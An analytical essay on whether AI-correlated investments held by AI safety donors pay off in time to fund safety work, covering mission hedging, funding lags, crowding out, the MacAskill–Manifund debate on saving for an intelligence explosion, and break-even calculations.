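# Will AI investments pay off in time to fund AI safety?

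## What is the timing problem?

Mission hedging is an investment strategy in which donors hold assets that gain value when the problem they work on gets worse or more urgent, so that they have more money to give when it is most needed. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, this usually means holding AI-correlated assets, which tend to rise in price when AI progress is faster than expected. Examples include shares in chipmakers and in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

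The timing problem is that AI investments may pay off too late to help fund AI safety. Most people who fund AI safety expect that transformative AI will eventually arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The decisive period is the time when safety spending can still change how that arrival goes. Investment gains that reach the donor after this period don't work as a hedge, however large they are.

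### Roth Tran's foundation

The strategy and its name come from the economist Brigitte Roth Tran. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, asked how much a charitable foundation should invest in a company whose business runs against the foundation's mission. Some people told foundations to sell such shares, while others told them to ignore what the company does and earn the best return they can. Roth Tran argued that some foundations should buy more of the company than an ordinary investor would, and the final version of her paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2019. The American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019), based on an interview with her, uses tobacco as an example. If a cigarette maker succeeds in weakening advertising laws, its share price rises, and an anti-smoking foundation that owns the shares has more money to fight back.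 If the company goes bankrupt, the foundation loses money it no longer needs.

Her model is short enough to state. The foundation has an endowment a₀ and faces a bad activity, such as smoking, at level b₀. It picks a portfolio. Then a shock moves two things at the same moment: the bad activity, which goes to b₁, and the return on the portfolio, r, which leaves the foundation with a₁ = a₀(1 + r). The foundation spends a₁ on its programme, and this brings the bad activity to its final level. Now suppose the foundation moves a little money from asset k to asset j. Write U_A for the good that one more dollar does at the moment of spending. Expected utility changes in proportion to

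a₀ · Cov(U_A, r_j − r_k) + a₀ · E[U_A] · E[r_j − r_k].

Any investor considers the expected-returns term. The covariance term is the hedge, and it is positive when asset j outperforms asset k in the states of the world where a dollar does more good. A foundation can therefore gain from holding tobacco shares even if they return somewhat less on average.

This works only if a dollar does more good when there is more smoking. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. First, some programmes help a fixed share of people for the same money. A campaign that persuades one smoker in a hundred gets 10,000 people to quit in a country with a million smokers and 20,000 in a country with two million. Second, some harms get worse at an increasing rate as they spread. For example, a species may survive losing part of its habitat but not the last piece.

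This model has almost no delays, because need and wealth rise together and the foundation spends straight afterwards. That simplification matters little for a tobacco charity. If the shares take two years to reflect a rise in smoking and the charity takes another year to run its campaign, most of the smokers are still there to help. An AI safety donor can't count on still being able to help after a similar delay.

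### From tobacco to AI

In 2018, Hauke Hillebrandt extended the strategy from foundations to altruists in general. He named AI as a promising case, in which altruists would own shares in the technology companies that might build dangerous systems and give the profits to people working to make those systems safe. Griffes (2019), in *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now*, made a closely related argument for investing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over years, with visible warning. Griffes reasoned that if takeoff is slow, publicly traded companies lead the research, and their shareholders collect much of the gain, then a donor should invest now and give much more later.

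Several readers objected that share prices already reflected the prospects of AI, so nobody should expect AI companies to beat the market. That is a good objection to a claim about average returns, but not to the hedge. As Brendon Wong pointed out in the same discussion, even if investors have priced in the chance that a company leads a takeoff, its shares will still jump if it does, just as a biotech share jumps when a regulator approves the company's drug. A fairly priced asset can be a good hedge if it does well in the futures being hedged against.

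AI safety donors found this attractive because many of them think their money matters more if AI moves fast, and many already held such assets. *AI stocks could crash* describes the wealth of many AI safety donors as closely correlated with AI stocks. Its examples are the funder Good Ventures, which appeared to still hold Meta shares, and donors with stakes in the frontier lab Anthropic. Only some of the donors were hedging on purpose. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* objects that the correlation may have the wrong sign, because AI shares may collapse in the worlds where AI goes badly.

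Richard Ngo raised the timing objection within five hours of Griffes's post. He replied that the proposal relied on an unstated assumption that the donor would be able to use the larger sum well enough to make up for the opportunities lost by waiting. He used the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. After those four years, Ngo wrote, a donor might have twice the money "but only 1 or 2 years to spend it on AI safety". Another commenter, ofer, added that the good done per dollar might fall sharply over time.

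The doubling is the weaker half of Ngo's argument because it assumes that the investment grows only as fast as the economy, and a portfolio concentrated in AI could grow much faster. The limit of one or two years is harder to get around, since a higher return doesn't extend it. Griffes initially accepted this point. In February 2021 he wrote, without giving reasons, that he now felt confident he could spend the gains in time.

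### Three delays

Between a burst of AI progress and a safety grant that has done its work there are three delays, and they add up.

The price lag is the delay between AI progress and the rise in an asset's price. Researchers inside a lab may know about a leap in capabilities months before investors do, and investors who know about it may doubt that profits will follow. The lag can also be negative, because investors who expect progress may bid up the price before it happens. A donor who thinks the market underrates AI is in effect betting on when other investors will come to agree, and the timing of a price change is usually harder to predict than its direction.

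The access lag is the delay between the rise in price and the day the holder can sell. A worker's pension may have doubled, but she can't spend it until she reaches retirement age. Holders of listed shares can sell them the same day, while holders of shares in a private lab may have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from staff and early holders at a set price. Griffes had assumed that listed companies would lead, with OpenAI as an awkward exception, but Anthropic has since become a second, very large exception.

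*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* estimates that the AI safety community has tens of billions of dollars and spends hundreds of millions a year, a few percent of its wealth. It attributes most of the gap to assets that are hard to sell. The figures are rough, and one commenter rejected the explanation, arguing that big funders could already spend ten times as much without running short of cash, but are held back by caution and the difficulty of making many more grants. Some of the delay is also plainly a choice. According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, Anthropic staff had a chance to sell shares in April 2026, and buyers could not get as many as they wanted because staff preferred to keep them.

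The spending lag is the delay between having cash and the work it pays for having an effect. Before a safety grant can have an effect, the donor has to find an organisation, the organisation has to hire, the staff have to produce something, and a lab or a government has to adopt it. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* granted that donors will know more in a few years, but thought that by then there would be much less time for new projects to get going. The post also treats early grants as an investment, because organisations that have money now can grow and absorb more later. If so, the spending lag depends partly on earlier donations, and a donor who waits will face a shorter lag if others have been funding organisations in the meantime.

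### A donor with $100 million

Suppose a donor's $100 million in AI-correlated assets grows tenfold to $1 billion. Suppose also that a grant takes six months to have an effect, and that the donor's staff can find at most $50 million of worthwhile grants a month. The six-month delay and the monthly limit are made up for illustration, and the example ignores tax.

If the price jumps one year before the decisive period ends, a donor who holds listed shares can sell them at once. Grants made in the final six months can't take effect in time, so the donor has six months to make useful grants and gets $300 million of the $1 billion out. The other $700 million comes too late, but the hedge still worked, because $300 million is three times what the donor could have given at the old price. If the donor holds private shares and must wait six months to sell them, the cash arrives too late for any of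 it to be useful. That donor would have done better to find a buyer before the jump and give away the $100 million.

The result is sensitive to both lags. This table shows how much the donor can spend in time, always with the price jump one year before the end:

| Access lag | Spending lag of 3 months | Spending lag of 6 months | Spending lag of 9 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $450 million | $300 million | $150 million |
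| 3 months | $300 million | $150 million | $0 |
| 6 months | $150 million | $0 | $0 |

If the price jumps one year after the decisive period ends, every cell of the table becomes zero. Neither faster grantmaking nor a hundredfold gain instead of a tenfold one would help, because the money would still arrive too late. The donor would also have missed the chance to spend the original $100 million during the decisive period, because it was invested in the shares.

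Prices don't usually move in one jump. If the same tenfold rise is spread evenly, in percentage terms, over two years centered on the deadline, the holding is worth about $316 million at the deadline. But with a six-month spending lag, the last useful grant goes out six months earlier, when the holding is worth about $178 million. The extra $138 million comes too late to use. The full tenfold gain arrives a year after the deadline, so a donor who waits for it can't fund anything in time.

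### What the decisive period assumes

The example gives the decisive period a fixed end date. Real donors don't know that date, so they can't tell beforehand whether the price will jump before or after it. A worse problem is that the faster AI progresses, the more the assets should gain and the sooner the period should end, so the hedge tends to pay most when there is least time to use the money.

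How long the period lasts depends a good deal on how AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an analysis of takeoff speeds, argued that if people can see AGI coming, they may do perhaps hundreds of times as much work on securing a good outcome as everyone had done before. A slower takeoff lets people do more of that work in sequence, with one result building on another. It also gives a donor who waits more time to spend, but the donor's money then arrives along with a great deal of other people's money and effort, so it may do less good.

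A single end date also lumps together work with very different deadlines. A research programme that needs three years has to start long before a campaign for an emergency law, so money could arrive too late for the research but in time for the campaign.

Some people reject the hard deadline, or at least put it much later. According to a summary by Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, the philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that large donors should invest now and give their money away once the intelligence explosion comes, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* reports that one of his reasons is that donors who wait can spend the money on AI systems that fully replace human labour, and can even have an aligned AI run the foundation. On this view, money buys the most during the explosion. *Contra MacAskill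 on saving money* replies that handing an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment comes close to letting AI take over, and that donors should spend while people still have some power.

The disagreement is about who will be in control during the explosion, and nobody has evidence that would settle it. But MacAskill's position also depends on timing. The shares must have risen, and the donor must be able to sell them, by the time the AI labour is on offer and while it still takes instructions from donors. On his view, the spending lag could shrink from months to days if AI systems do the work. In the table above, a donor who could sell at once would then have nearly the full year for grants. The limit of $50 million a month, which reflects how fast human staff can find good projects, might no longer apply either.

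## Does safety money lose value once AI progress is obvious?

The good a dollar does depends on when it is spent, unlike in the example of the donor with $100 million, where every dollar did the same good until the deadline. A gift in 2026 may pay for something that a gift ten times as large can't buy in 2029, or the reverse may be true. If a dollar does a tenth as much good by the time the donor spends it, a tenfold return on an investment only breaks even.

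Roth Tran's hedge works only if a dollar does more good when the asset has done well. That holds in her example of an anti-smoking foundation that owns tobacco shares, because a boom in smoking doesn't enrich other anti-smoking charities. A boom in AI, however, enriches other AI safety donors and alarms politicians and wealthy people who had ignored the subject. If the new money from these groups lowers the value of the next dollar more than the greater urgency raises it, the covariance term in her formula turns negative. AI shares are then the opposite of a hedge, and are worth holding only if their expected return is high enough to compensate.

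### Other people's money

One donor's money loses value as other money arrives for the same work, an effect called crowding out. Suppose a safety group will receive $2 million this year and $20 million next year from everyone else. A donor with $500,000 can raise this year's budget by 25 percent or next year's by 2.5 percent. Groups usually spend their first dollars on what they need most, so the gift probably does far more good this year. If each 1 percent increase in the budget does the same amount of good in either year, the donor would have to turn the $500,000 into $5 million within the year for waiting to do as much good.

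Several donors might supply the $20 million. Anthropic's staff and founders hold shares worth many billions of dollars, and all the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Good Ventures, is worth more than $10 billion and may spend perhaps half of it on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has committed $25 billion over an unspecified period, but its causes include life science and community programmes. Rich people who come to the subject late might also give. The investor Paul Tudor Jones, for example, began to talk publicly about catastrophic risks from AI in 2025. Governments may follow if voters start to worry.

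Funders try to pay for the best projects first, so a late donor chooses among the projects that earlier donors turned down. Some of the good early projects will no longer be available, because their founders ran out of money and took other jobs.

Crowding out won't affect every kind of work equally, though. Most AI safety money is tax-deductible in the United States, and the law limits how much lobbying it can pay for. Much of the Anthropic money will come with the same limit. A US donor can give a federal candidate at most $7,000 directly, so one billionaire can't replace a thousand ordinary contributors. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation without damaging its independence. And people who made their fortunes at AI labs may not want to pay for campaigns to halt AI development. Donors willing to fund lobbying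 or critics of the labs could therefore arrive late and still find this work short of money, while those who plan to fund research into how AI models work internally, which the labs themselves value, should expect many other funders.

### Work that needs years

Some work can't go faster even with more money. A new advocacy group needs time to earn the trust of the officials it wants to advise. A young researcher who joins the field in 2028 may not do useful independent work until 2030. The risks of nuclear war and pandemics may grow as AGI gets closer, and some preparation for them is slow too. It can involve running a pilot factory or testing which crops grow in the cold and dim light of a nuclear winter, and those tests take at least as long as the crops take to grow.

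Laws often start small and grow slowly. The US Civil Rights Act of 1957 was weak, but it set precedents that helped Congress pass the much stronger acts of 1964 and 1965. Social Security also began as a small programme. Supporters of early spending on AI policy hope that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will grow in the same way. Plenty of other small programmes stayed small, so these examples show only that early spending can pay off.

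When funding grows faster than the supply of trained people, part of it goes into higher pay. People in the field disagree about how bad that is. One researcher who had stopped doing safety work partly because of the money said that many nonprofit salaries were below $120,000, while people in the field could earn far more at an AI company. Higher pay might bring such people back. Others point to researchers who have done good work on grants of a few thousand dollars, and think the field should fund more people rather than raise salaries. Even if higher pay attracts people, they need time to become useful, so raising salaries in the last year of the decisive period would do little.

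### Politics once voters care

In 2025, AI safety advocates were spending roughly $10 million a year to influence US policy, up from almost nothing a couple of years before. The same year, leading figures in the AI industry announced plans to spend more than $100 million to resist regulation. The industry's side includes big technology companies and investors with large holdings in AI and crypto, so faster AI progress would make these opponents richer too.

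The growing wealth of AI safety's opponents is often offered as a reason to give early, but it isn't enough by itself. Suppose safety donors have $10 million, their opponents have $100 million, and AI shares then rise tenfold. If both sides hold AI shares, the opponents still have ten times as much. If the safety donors hold cash instead, the opponents end up with a hundred times as much. The opponents' wealth is therefore a reason to avoid cash, but it is a reason to give early only if political money achieves more before many others are spending on the issue.

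Safety money probably does lose value once AI progress is obvious. In 2025 hardly any American voters chose a candidate because of AI, and politicians are easier to persuade before they have taken a position and campaigned on it. Early ideas also tend to stick. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* helped spread the idea that AI is a race between countries, and anyone who now proposes slowing down has to argue against it. After a serious AI accident or mass layoffs, voters might care about AI as much as inflation. Politicians would then follow the voters, and donors' money would have less influence.

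That would help a safety donor if voters wanted what the donor wants. But someone still has to write the law, and in a crisis officials turn to people they already know. A donor who pays for expert staff in 2026 may influence a bill in 2028, while one who starts hiring after the accident will probably miss the vote. So politics may be the area where late money loses the most value.

### What late money can buy

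A donor who waits will know more. By 2028 it may be clear which labs are ahead, which safety techniques work and which politicians matter. One donor put a good part of their wealth into a donor-advised fund, a US charitable account where gifts are irrevocable but the donor can recommend grants to charities later. Within a year the donor had concluded that the best uses of the money weren't charities, so the fund couldn't pay for them.

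Another donor illustrated the same idea with invented numbers. Suppose $1 for your favourite project today does as much good as $1.70 for it in a year. You might change your mind about the project, so $1.40 that you can spend on anything in a year may be as good as $1.70 that you must spend on today's favourite. The chance to learn would then cut the return you need to justify waiting from 70 percent to 40 percent, making up for less than half of what is lost by waiting. Much of what donors learn in a year also comes from work that somebody paid for during that year. A single donor can wait and learn from everyone else's grants, but if all donors wait, there will be much less to learn from.

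Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI, have a much more ambitious reason to wait. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 Forethought podcast about early-stage research, they set out the full case for holding most philanthropic money until the intelligence explosion.

They argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow 10- to 100-fold, because the market doesn't seem to have priced it in. They also argue that AGI isn't a hard deadline. After AI systems can do the intellectual work people do, people may still be deciding who holds power and what the new technology is for, and a donor can try to influence those decisions.

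The third step is about what money can buy at that point. Today, doubling a safety group's budget doesn't double its output, because the group still has to find, train and manage people. If AI systems can do the whole job, the group can put a thousand extra workers on a problem the same day. MacAskill and Davidson think this would remove the hiring bottleneck. Things that mostly take thought to make would also become cheap compared with things that need steel or land. The two expect a window of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. For example, AI might make invention so cheap that a donor could pay for a new drug directly and let anyone make it. They also propose buying large amounts of computing power to run AI researchers in fields such as defence against engineered diseases, information security and AI interpretability, the study of what happens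 inside AI models. They would fund neglected subjects that need little equipment too, such as population ethics.

If they are right about AI labour, the case for crowding out is also weaker. Extra money does less good today largely because good people and projects are scarce. If the supply of workers could grow with the money, a hundred billion dollars might fund nearly as much useful work per dollar as one billion. But donors would still have to compete with AI labs for computers at a time when the labs would want them badly.

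Whether safety money has a deadline also depends on what the donor is worried about. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives, some possible futures are enormously better than others, so steering towards the best of them may matter more than preventing extinction. Much of that steering could happen during or after the intelligence explosion. A donor who mainly fears losing control of the first very powerful AI systems has a much earlier deadline, because the research has to be finished before a lab builds them. These two donors could sensibly give at different times even if they agreed on all the facts.

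Besides crowding out, MacAskill and Davidson raised other objections to their own case. Too much money could attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world might have fewer problems worth a donor's money. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because a small donor can fill a gap today without running into the hiring bottleneck.

They also worried that donors' values might drift over a long saving period. This risk is serious for people who expect to become very rich in their thirties, and few of them have so far given away millions soon after a windfall. Donors can reduce the risk by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a written constitution, but they then lose some of the freedom to change course that made waiting attractive, as the owner of the donor-advised fund did.

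MacAskill worries most that good philanthropy may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time, and that no amount of AI labour can speed this up. If a foundation has to run a programme, see how people respond and correct it four times, and each round takes six months, the work will take two years even if AI researchers design each round overnight. In a one-year explosion, a foundation that starts when the explosion does will finish only two rounds. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had similarly written in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) that by default "we simply won't have time for extended deliberation and slow trial and error". They added that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion.

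This worry is a good reason to start programmes early but a weak reason to make them big. A foundation can find and fix its mistakes while spending $5 million, then spend $500 million on the corrected programme.

### Five percent or half

Manifund replied in August 2026 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Manifund had seen a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and it thought the figure should be 30 to 50 percent. For a donor with $1 billion to give, MacAskill's figure comes to $50 million and Manifund's to between $300 million and $500 million. The draft doesn't seem to have become a paper. In late November 2026, the newest article on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page was from June.

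Part of the large gap between 5 and 30 percent may come from the size of the donors' fortunes. Manifund reports that MacAskill put the good opportunities available now at "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". At $300 million a year, they would absorb about $1 billion by the end of 2029. That is 5 percent of $20 billion, and AI safety donors together have roughly that much wealth or more. So someone could reach 5 percent just by dividing the good grants on offer by the money available. To defend 30 percent, Manifund has to show that there are many more good grants than MacAskill thinks.

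Manifund's attempt to do so isn't very convincing. It notes that about $20 billion will go into the 2026 US election, and argues that wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. But that total covers all sides and every issue, so it doesn't show how many good uses a safety donor could find for the next $100 million. Manifund also suggests, half joking, that a donor could buy Hampshire College or give $100 million to Manifund's own regranting programme, which gives people budgets to make their own grants. It is easy to find ways to spend money, and Manifund has an obvious interest in the second idea.

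Its argument about crowding out is better. Donors who expect an intelligence explosion already own AI shares, and many have promised money they can't give yet because they can't sell their shares. Manifund imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for a tenfold gain, the $100 billion a year that other people are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1 percent of a trillion. The numbers are only illustrative, but the donor's portion of the funding falls because other donors start giving in the meantime. Rising share prices don't cause the drop, since all holders gain equally from them.

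Manifund's prediction that new donors will crowd out other gifts seems to conflict with its claim that donors rarely go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones. The only exception it names is MacKenzie Scott. If such quick increases are rare, new donors will probably be slow too, and crowding out will come later than Manifund predicts. If new donors can increase their giving quickly, so can a donor who has waited. Both claims could hold if new donors hurried money into the few organisations they had heard of. That would crowd out gifts to famous groups but leave obscure ones about as poor as before.

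MacAskill and Manifund disagree less about long-term preparation. MacAskill divides giving into what a donor would have funded anyway, investment for later, and spending now that lets donors give more and better at the crucial time. He thinks the third kind will often look best. Manifund replies that ordinary grants already do this, because they help organisations find out what works and build a reputation, and they give funders results to evaluate. Many probably do, but funding an established group's running costs for another year doesn't obviously make anyone more able to use a billion dollars in 2029.

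Manifund fears that people will have lost control by the time MacAskill wants to spend. It also points out that AI systems can already do many tasks, though they can't yet replace safety staff, and it wants donors to scale up their use now. This weakens the case for holding money back until a particular date. If AI labour improves gradually, it won't become a bargain on any single day, and donors can buy a little each year while learning to manage it. MacAskill could reply that the last and best AI workers will be worth far more than the early ones. If so, the advantage comes from spending in the final months, when it is least clear that AI systems will still follow human instructions.

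Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was harsher. In a passage that a reader quoted under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, he called MacAskill's position "bonkers" and argued that by the time the money is spent, everyone will be dead, people will have lost for good, or they will be winning and money will be abundant. His list leaves out the case MacAskill has in mind, in which the outcome is still open during the intelligence explosion and some important work still lacks money. Mowshowitz may think this case very unlikely, but his list doesn't show that it is.

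### What happened in 2025 and 2026

AI became a leading public issue in these two years, so we can begin to check some of the predictions. An earlier comparison is May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people in the field expected a rush of new donors, but all the public attention brought in little new money at first. The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had been a big funder, had just taken a lot of money out of the field, which may have hidden some growth.

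AI safety funding has grown quickly since then. In 2025 the field was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, including about $100 million on technical research. By one estimate, funding is $1.6 billion in 2026 and growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. That growth rate implies $1 billion in 2025, which is more than the hundreds of millions above, probably because people count different things as safety work.

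If crowding out had already begun, good projects would find money easily and grantmakers would be funding weaker ones. In 2025, grantmakers and people running safety groups reported roughly the opposite. They said that the bar for funding was high, that promising projects on Manifund got only part of what they asked for or nothing, and that respected organisations struggled to raise money. By mid-2026, well-known groups such as METR could expect support, but public campaigns and untested projects still struggled, and good applicants often waited three to six months for a decision. These are impressions, several of them from people who want donors to give sooner, but they suggest that the bar hasn't fallen much for unusual projects, even though total funding has risen a lot.

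The high bar is a little puzzling, because large funders can also see the wave coming. If they expect money to do much less good in 2028, they should spend more now, until a dollar does about as much good in either year, and that would already have lowered the bar. Either they doubt that the wave will be large, or they can't find and check grants any faster. The second explanation fits the long waits and the fact that two organisations, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Longview Philanthropy, control most of the money in the field. Donors who can judge small projects themselves therefore have an opportunity now, even if they think MacAskill is right about the big fortunes.

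There is less evidence about government funding. CAISI is still small for a government body. If public money were crowding out donors anywhere, it would probably be in testing AI models, since government bodies now do this and the labs test their own. Some donors already doubt that another dollar for nonprofit testing adds much.

Politics has gone roughly as supporters of early giving predicted. Candidates who care about AI safety ran for office in 2026, the Trump administration was working out its position on AI, and the industry had announced its $100 million before most voters were paying attention. The opponents' money came before the large increase in philanthropic money, which is still on its way. This suggests that safety money doesn't lose most of its value when AI progress becomes obvious. Outside politics, its value should fall once other donors can sell their shares and have learned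 to give the money away, which may be years later.

How much value safety money loses depends on how fast total funding grows. A donor with $100 million has the equivalent of about 6 percent of the estimated $1.6 billion in total funding for 2026. If funding keeps growing 1.6 times a year, it will reach about $6.6 billion in 2029. If the donor's shares rise tenfold by then, the resulting $1 billion will equal about 15 percent of the total, so waiting is better by this measure. That stops being true if other donors give more than $16 billion a year. They have the money to do that, or soon will, but rich organisations don't always spend quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reportedly holds several hundred million dollars and paid out only about $30 million in 2025.

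## How large a return justifies waiting?

A donor who has estimated how much good a dollar will do in 2029 can work out how much an asset must grow by then to be worth holding. The calculation takes one line but requires three numbers, only one of which is an expected return.

### The break-even rule

Take one dollar's worth of an AI-correlated asset. If the donor sells it today and gives the dollar away, it does a certain amount of good, which we can count as 1. If the donor holds it until a later date, the result depends on three things:

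- G, the growth multiple, is the asset's price on that date divided by its price today.
- V is the good a dollar does on that date, relative to a dollar today.
- P is the chance that the donor can sell the asset and make the grants before the decisive period ends.

Suppose that money which misses the deadline does no good at all. Holding then does G × V with probability P and nothing otherwise, so the donor should hold if

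G × V × P > 1.

The smallest growth multiple that justifies waiting is therefore 1 / (V × P). If a dollar given later will do half as much good as one given now, and the donor has an 80 percent chance of selling in time, the asset has to grow 2.5-fold. Even a tenfold return, the low end of Forethought's range, can fall short. If a later dollar will do a fifth as much good and the chance of selling in time is 40 percent, waiting does only 0.8 times as much expected good as giving now, so the donor should give now.

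A price lag lowers G because the price hasn't risen yet on the chosen date. Access and spending lags lower P.

Mowshowitz in effect counts late money as worthless, which is too harsh for some donors. If a dollar that misses the deadline still does some good L, the condition becomes G × (P × V + (1 − P) × L) > 1. With a tenfold gain, an L of 0.1 is enough for late money to do as much good as the original dollar would have done today. A donor who would happily spend the money on global health, or who expects important decisions to remain open after AGI, might well put L that high.

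The donor who valued $1 today as much as $1.70 in a year was estimating V at about 0.59, or 0.71 after counting the chance to learn and change projects. Learning makes a bigger difference over longer waits. If the same numbers hold for three years, the asset has to grow 4.9-fold to justify the wait, or 2.7-fold with learning.

### A falling and a rising schedule

Nobody knows how V will change, so the table applies the rule to two schedules with invented numbers. In the falling schedule, other donors and public attention arrive quickly, and V is 1.0 in 2027, 0.7 in 2028, 0.4 in 2029 and 0.1 in 2030. In the rising schedule, AI labour makes money more useful, and V is 1.0, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 in the same years. For each schedule, the table gives the break-even multiple, measured from 2027, for a donor who is sure to sell in time and for one who has an even chance of doing so.

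| Year | Falling: value of a dollar | Break-even, sure to sell | Break-even, even chance | Rising: value of a dollar | Break-even, sure to sell | Break-even, even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| 2028 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2029 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 2030 | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Under the rising schedule, a donor who can sell in time could lose half the money by 2030 and still break even, so waiting would be justified even if the donor held cash instead of AI shares.

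On the falling schedule, the return needed to justify waiting rises every year. It is 43 percent from 2027 to 2028, 75 percent from 2028 to 2029, and 300 percent from 2029 to 2030. A donor who was right to hold in 2027 can therefore be wrong to hold in 2029, even with the same asset and the same expected growth.

Suppose the shares rise tenfold from 2027 to 2030, at a steady 115 percent a year. On the falling schedule, giving them in 2028 does 1.5 times as much good as giving them in 2027, and giving them in 2029 does 1.9 times as much. The best plan is to sell in 2029, at less than half the final price, because waiting until 2030 for the whole tenfold gain does only as much good as giving in 2027. If the price instead stays flat until 2029 and rises tenfold in the last year, giving does 0.7 times as much good in 2028 as in 2027, 0.4 times as much in 2029 and the same amount in 2030, so no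 date beats giving at the start.

A hundredfold rise would change the answer only slightly. The shares would then do 8.6 units of good if sold in 2029 and 10 if sold in 2030. Waiting until 2030 would be worthwhile only if the chance of selling in time were at least 86 percent of what it was in 2029.

### When a late payoff reverses the hedge

The rule so far multiplies single best guesses. A donor who is unsure about G and V has to average over possible futures, and the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages:

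average of (G × V) = (average G) × (average V) + Cov(G, V).

The covariance is the same hedging term as in Roth Tran's formula.

Suppose two futures are equally likely. If AI moves fast, the shares rise tenfold, and if it moves slowly, their price stays the same. Safety work is more urgent in the fast future, so a dollar spent then does 1.5 units of good, against 0.5 in the slow one. On average, the shares grow 5.5-fold and a dollar spent does 1 unit of good, so multiplying the averages gives 5.5 units per dollar invested. The actual average is (15 + 0.5) / 2, or 7.75. The extra 2.25 is the benefit of the hedge.

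Now suppose that in the fast future the cash arrives after the decisive period and does nothing. The average value of a dollar falls to 0.25. The average value of waiting is also 0.25, because the shares grow only in the future where money is useless, leaving the donor with just the original dollar in the other. The donor would therefore do four times as much good by giving today, even though the shares still soar when AI becomes dangerous. Multiplying the average return by the average value of a dollar gives about 1.4, which wrongly favors waiting because it leaves out the covariance, now about −1.1.

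*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* argues that an asset's returns need to be higher when money does more good, and that having higher returns when the world is worse doesn't help by itself. Money might do the most good in futures that are already going well. An investment that pays off in those futures raises the average amount of good but widens the gap between good and bad futures, which the post calls "mission leveraging". MacAskill's plan looks more like leveraging than hedging, since he wants money for the futures in which humanity survives and can still choose between a decent outcome and a superb one.

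The usual case for mission hedging assumes that money does more good when the danger is greater. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, which tries to work out how much of a portfolio should go into mission-correlated assets, assumes that this increase is directly proportional to the size of the problem. That is reasonable for carbon dioxide in the air, because more of it leaves more to clean up. In AI safety, the proportion could break down when the problem is largest.

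In ordinary years the covariance is small. *When to diversify?* converts it into a "mission-correlated return", a yearly percentage that an investor can add to the financial return. It equals the correlation between the asset and the good done per dollar, multiplied by the volatility of each. With a correlation of 0.3, a volatility of 40 percent a year for the shares and 10 percent for the good done per dollar, it is 1.2 percent a year. The post suggests that an AI safety donor might put about 20 percent of a portfolio into AI shares for this reason. But 1.2 percent is small next to the 43 or 75 percent a year required under the falling schedule. The hedge is worth a lot only if a big jump in prices comes while money can still do a lot of good, and the post warns that its approximation works best over short periods and for less volatile assets.

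### When every donor holds the same shares

AI safety donors invest alongside one another, and most of their wealth rises and falls with AI. Suppose total spending on safety is T this year and the next dollar does k / T of good, so the good it does halves whenever total spending doubles. A donor who gives w dollars now, where w is small relative to T, does about wk / T of good.

If the donor waits, the shares grow by a factor G. Other donors own the same shares and spend the same fraction of their wealth, so their gains also multiply total spending by G. New donors multiply it by a further factor N. The donor then has Gw dollars, each doing k / (GNT), and the good done is

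Gw × k / (GNT) = (wk / T) / N.

G has cancelled. A tenfold gain and a hundredfold gain are equally useless, and waiting loses if any new donors turn up.

Manifund's example of the $1 billion donor is a special case. The donor's share of all funding falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 50. The $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give is also 50 times this year's total of $2 billion, so the whole loss comes from N.

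A donor's gain from waiting cancels out only if other donors spend their gains. If they don't, total spending doesn't rise with share prices, and a donor who gives from a tenfold gain keeps much of the advantage. That is why the donor with $100 million came out ahead earlier. Total funding rose only about fourfold while the donor's money rose tenfold, so G × V was about 2.4. How quickly rich donors learn to spend matters more here than their share prices.

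The assumption that V falls in exact proportion to the total is also stronger than it looks. It follows from logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of the total does the same amount of good. *Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints* assumes logarithmic utility for the joint wealth of altruists. If V falls more slowly, its fall offsets only part of a shared gain.

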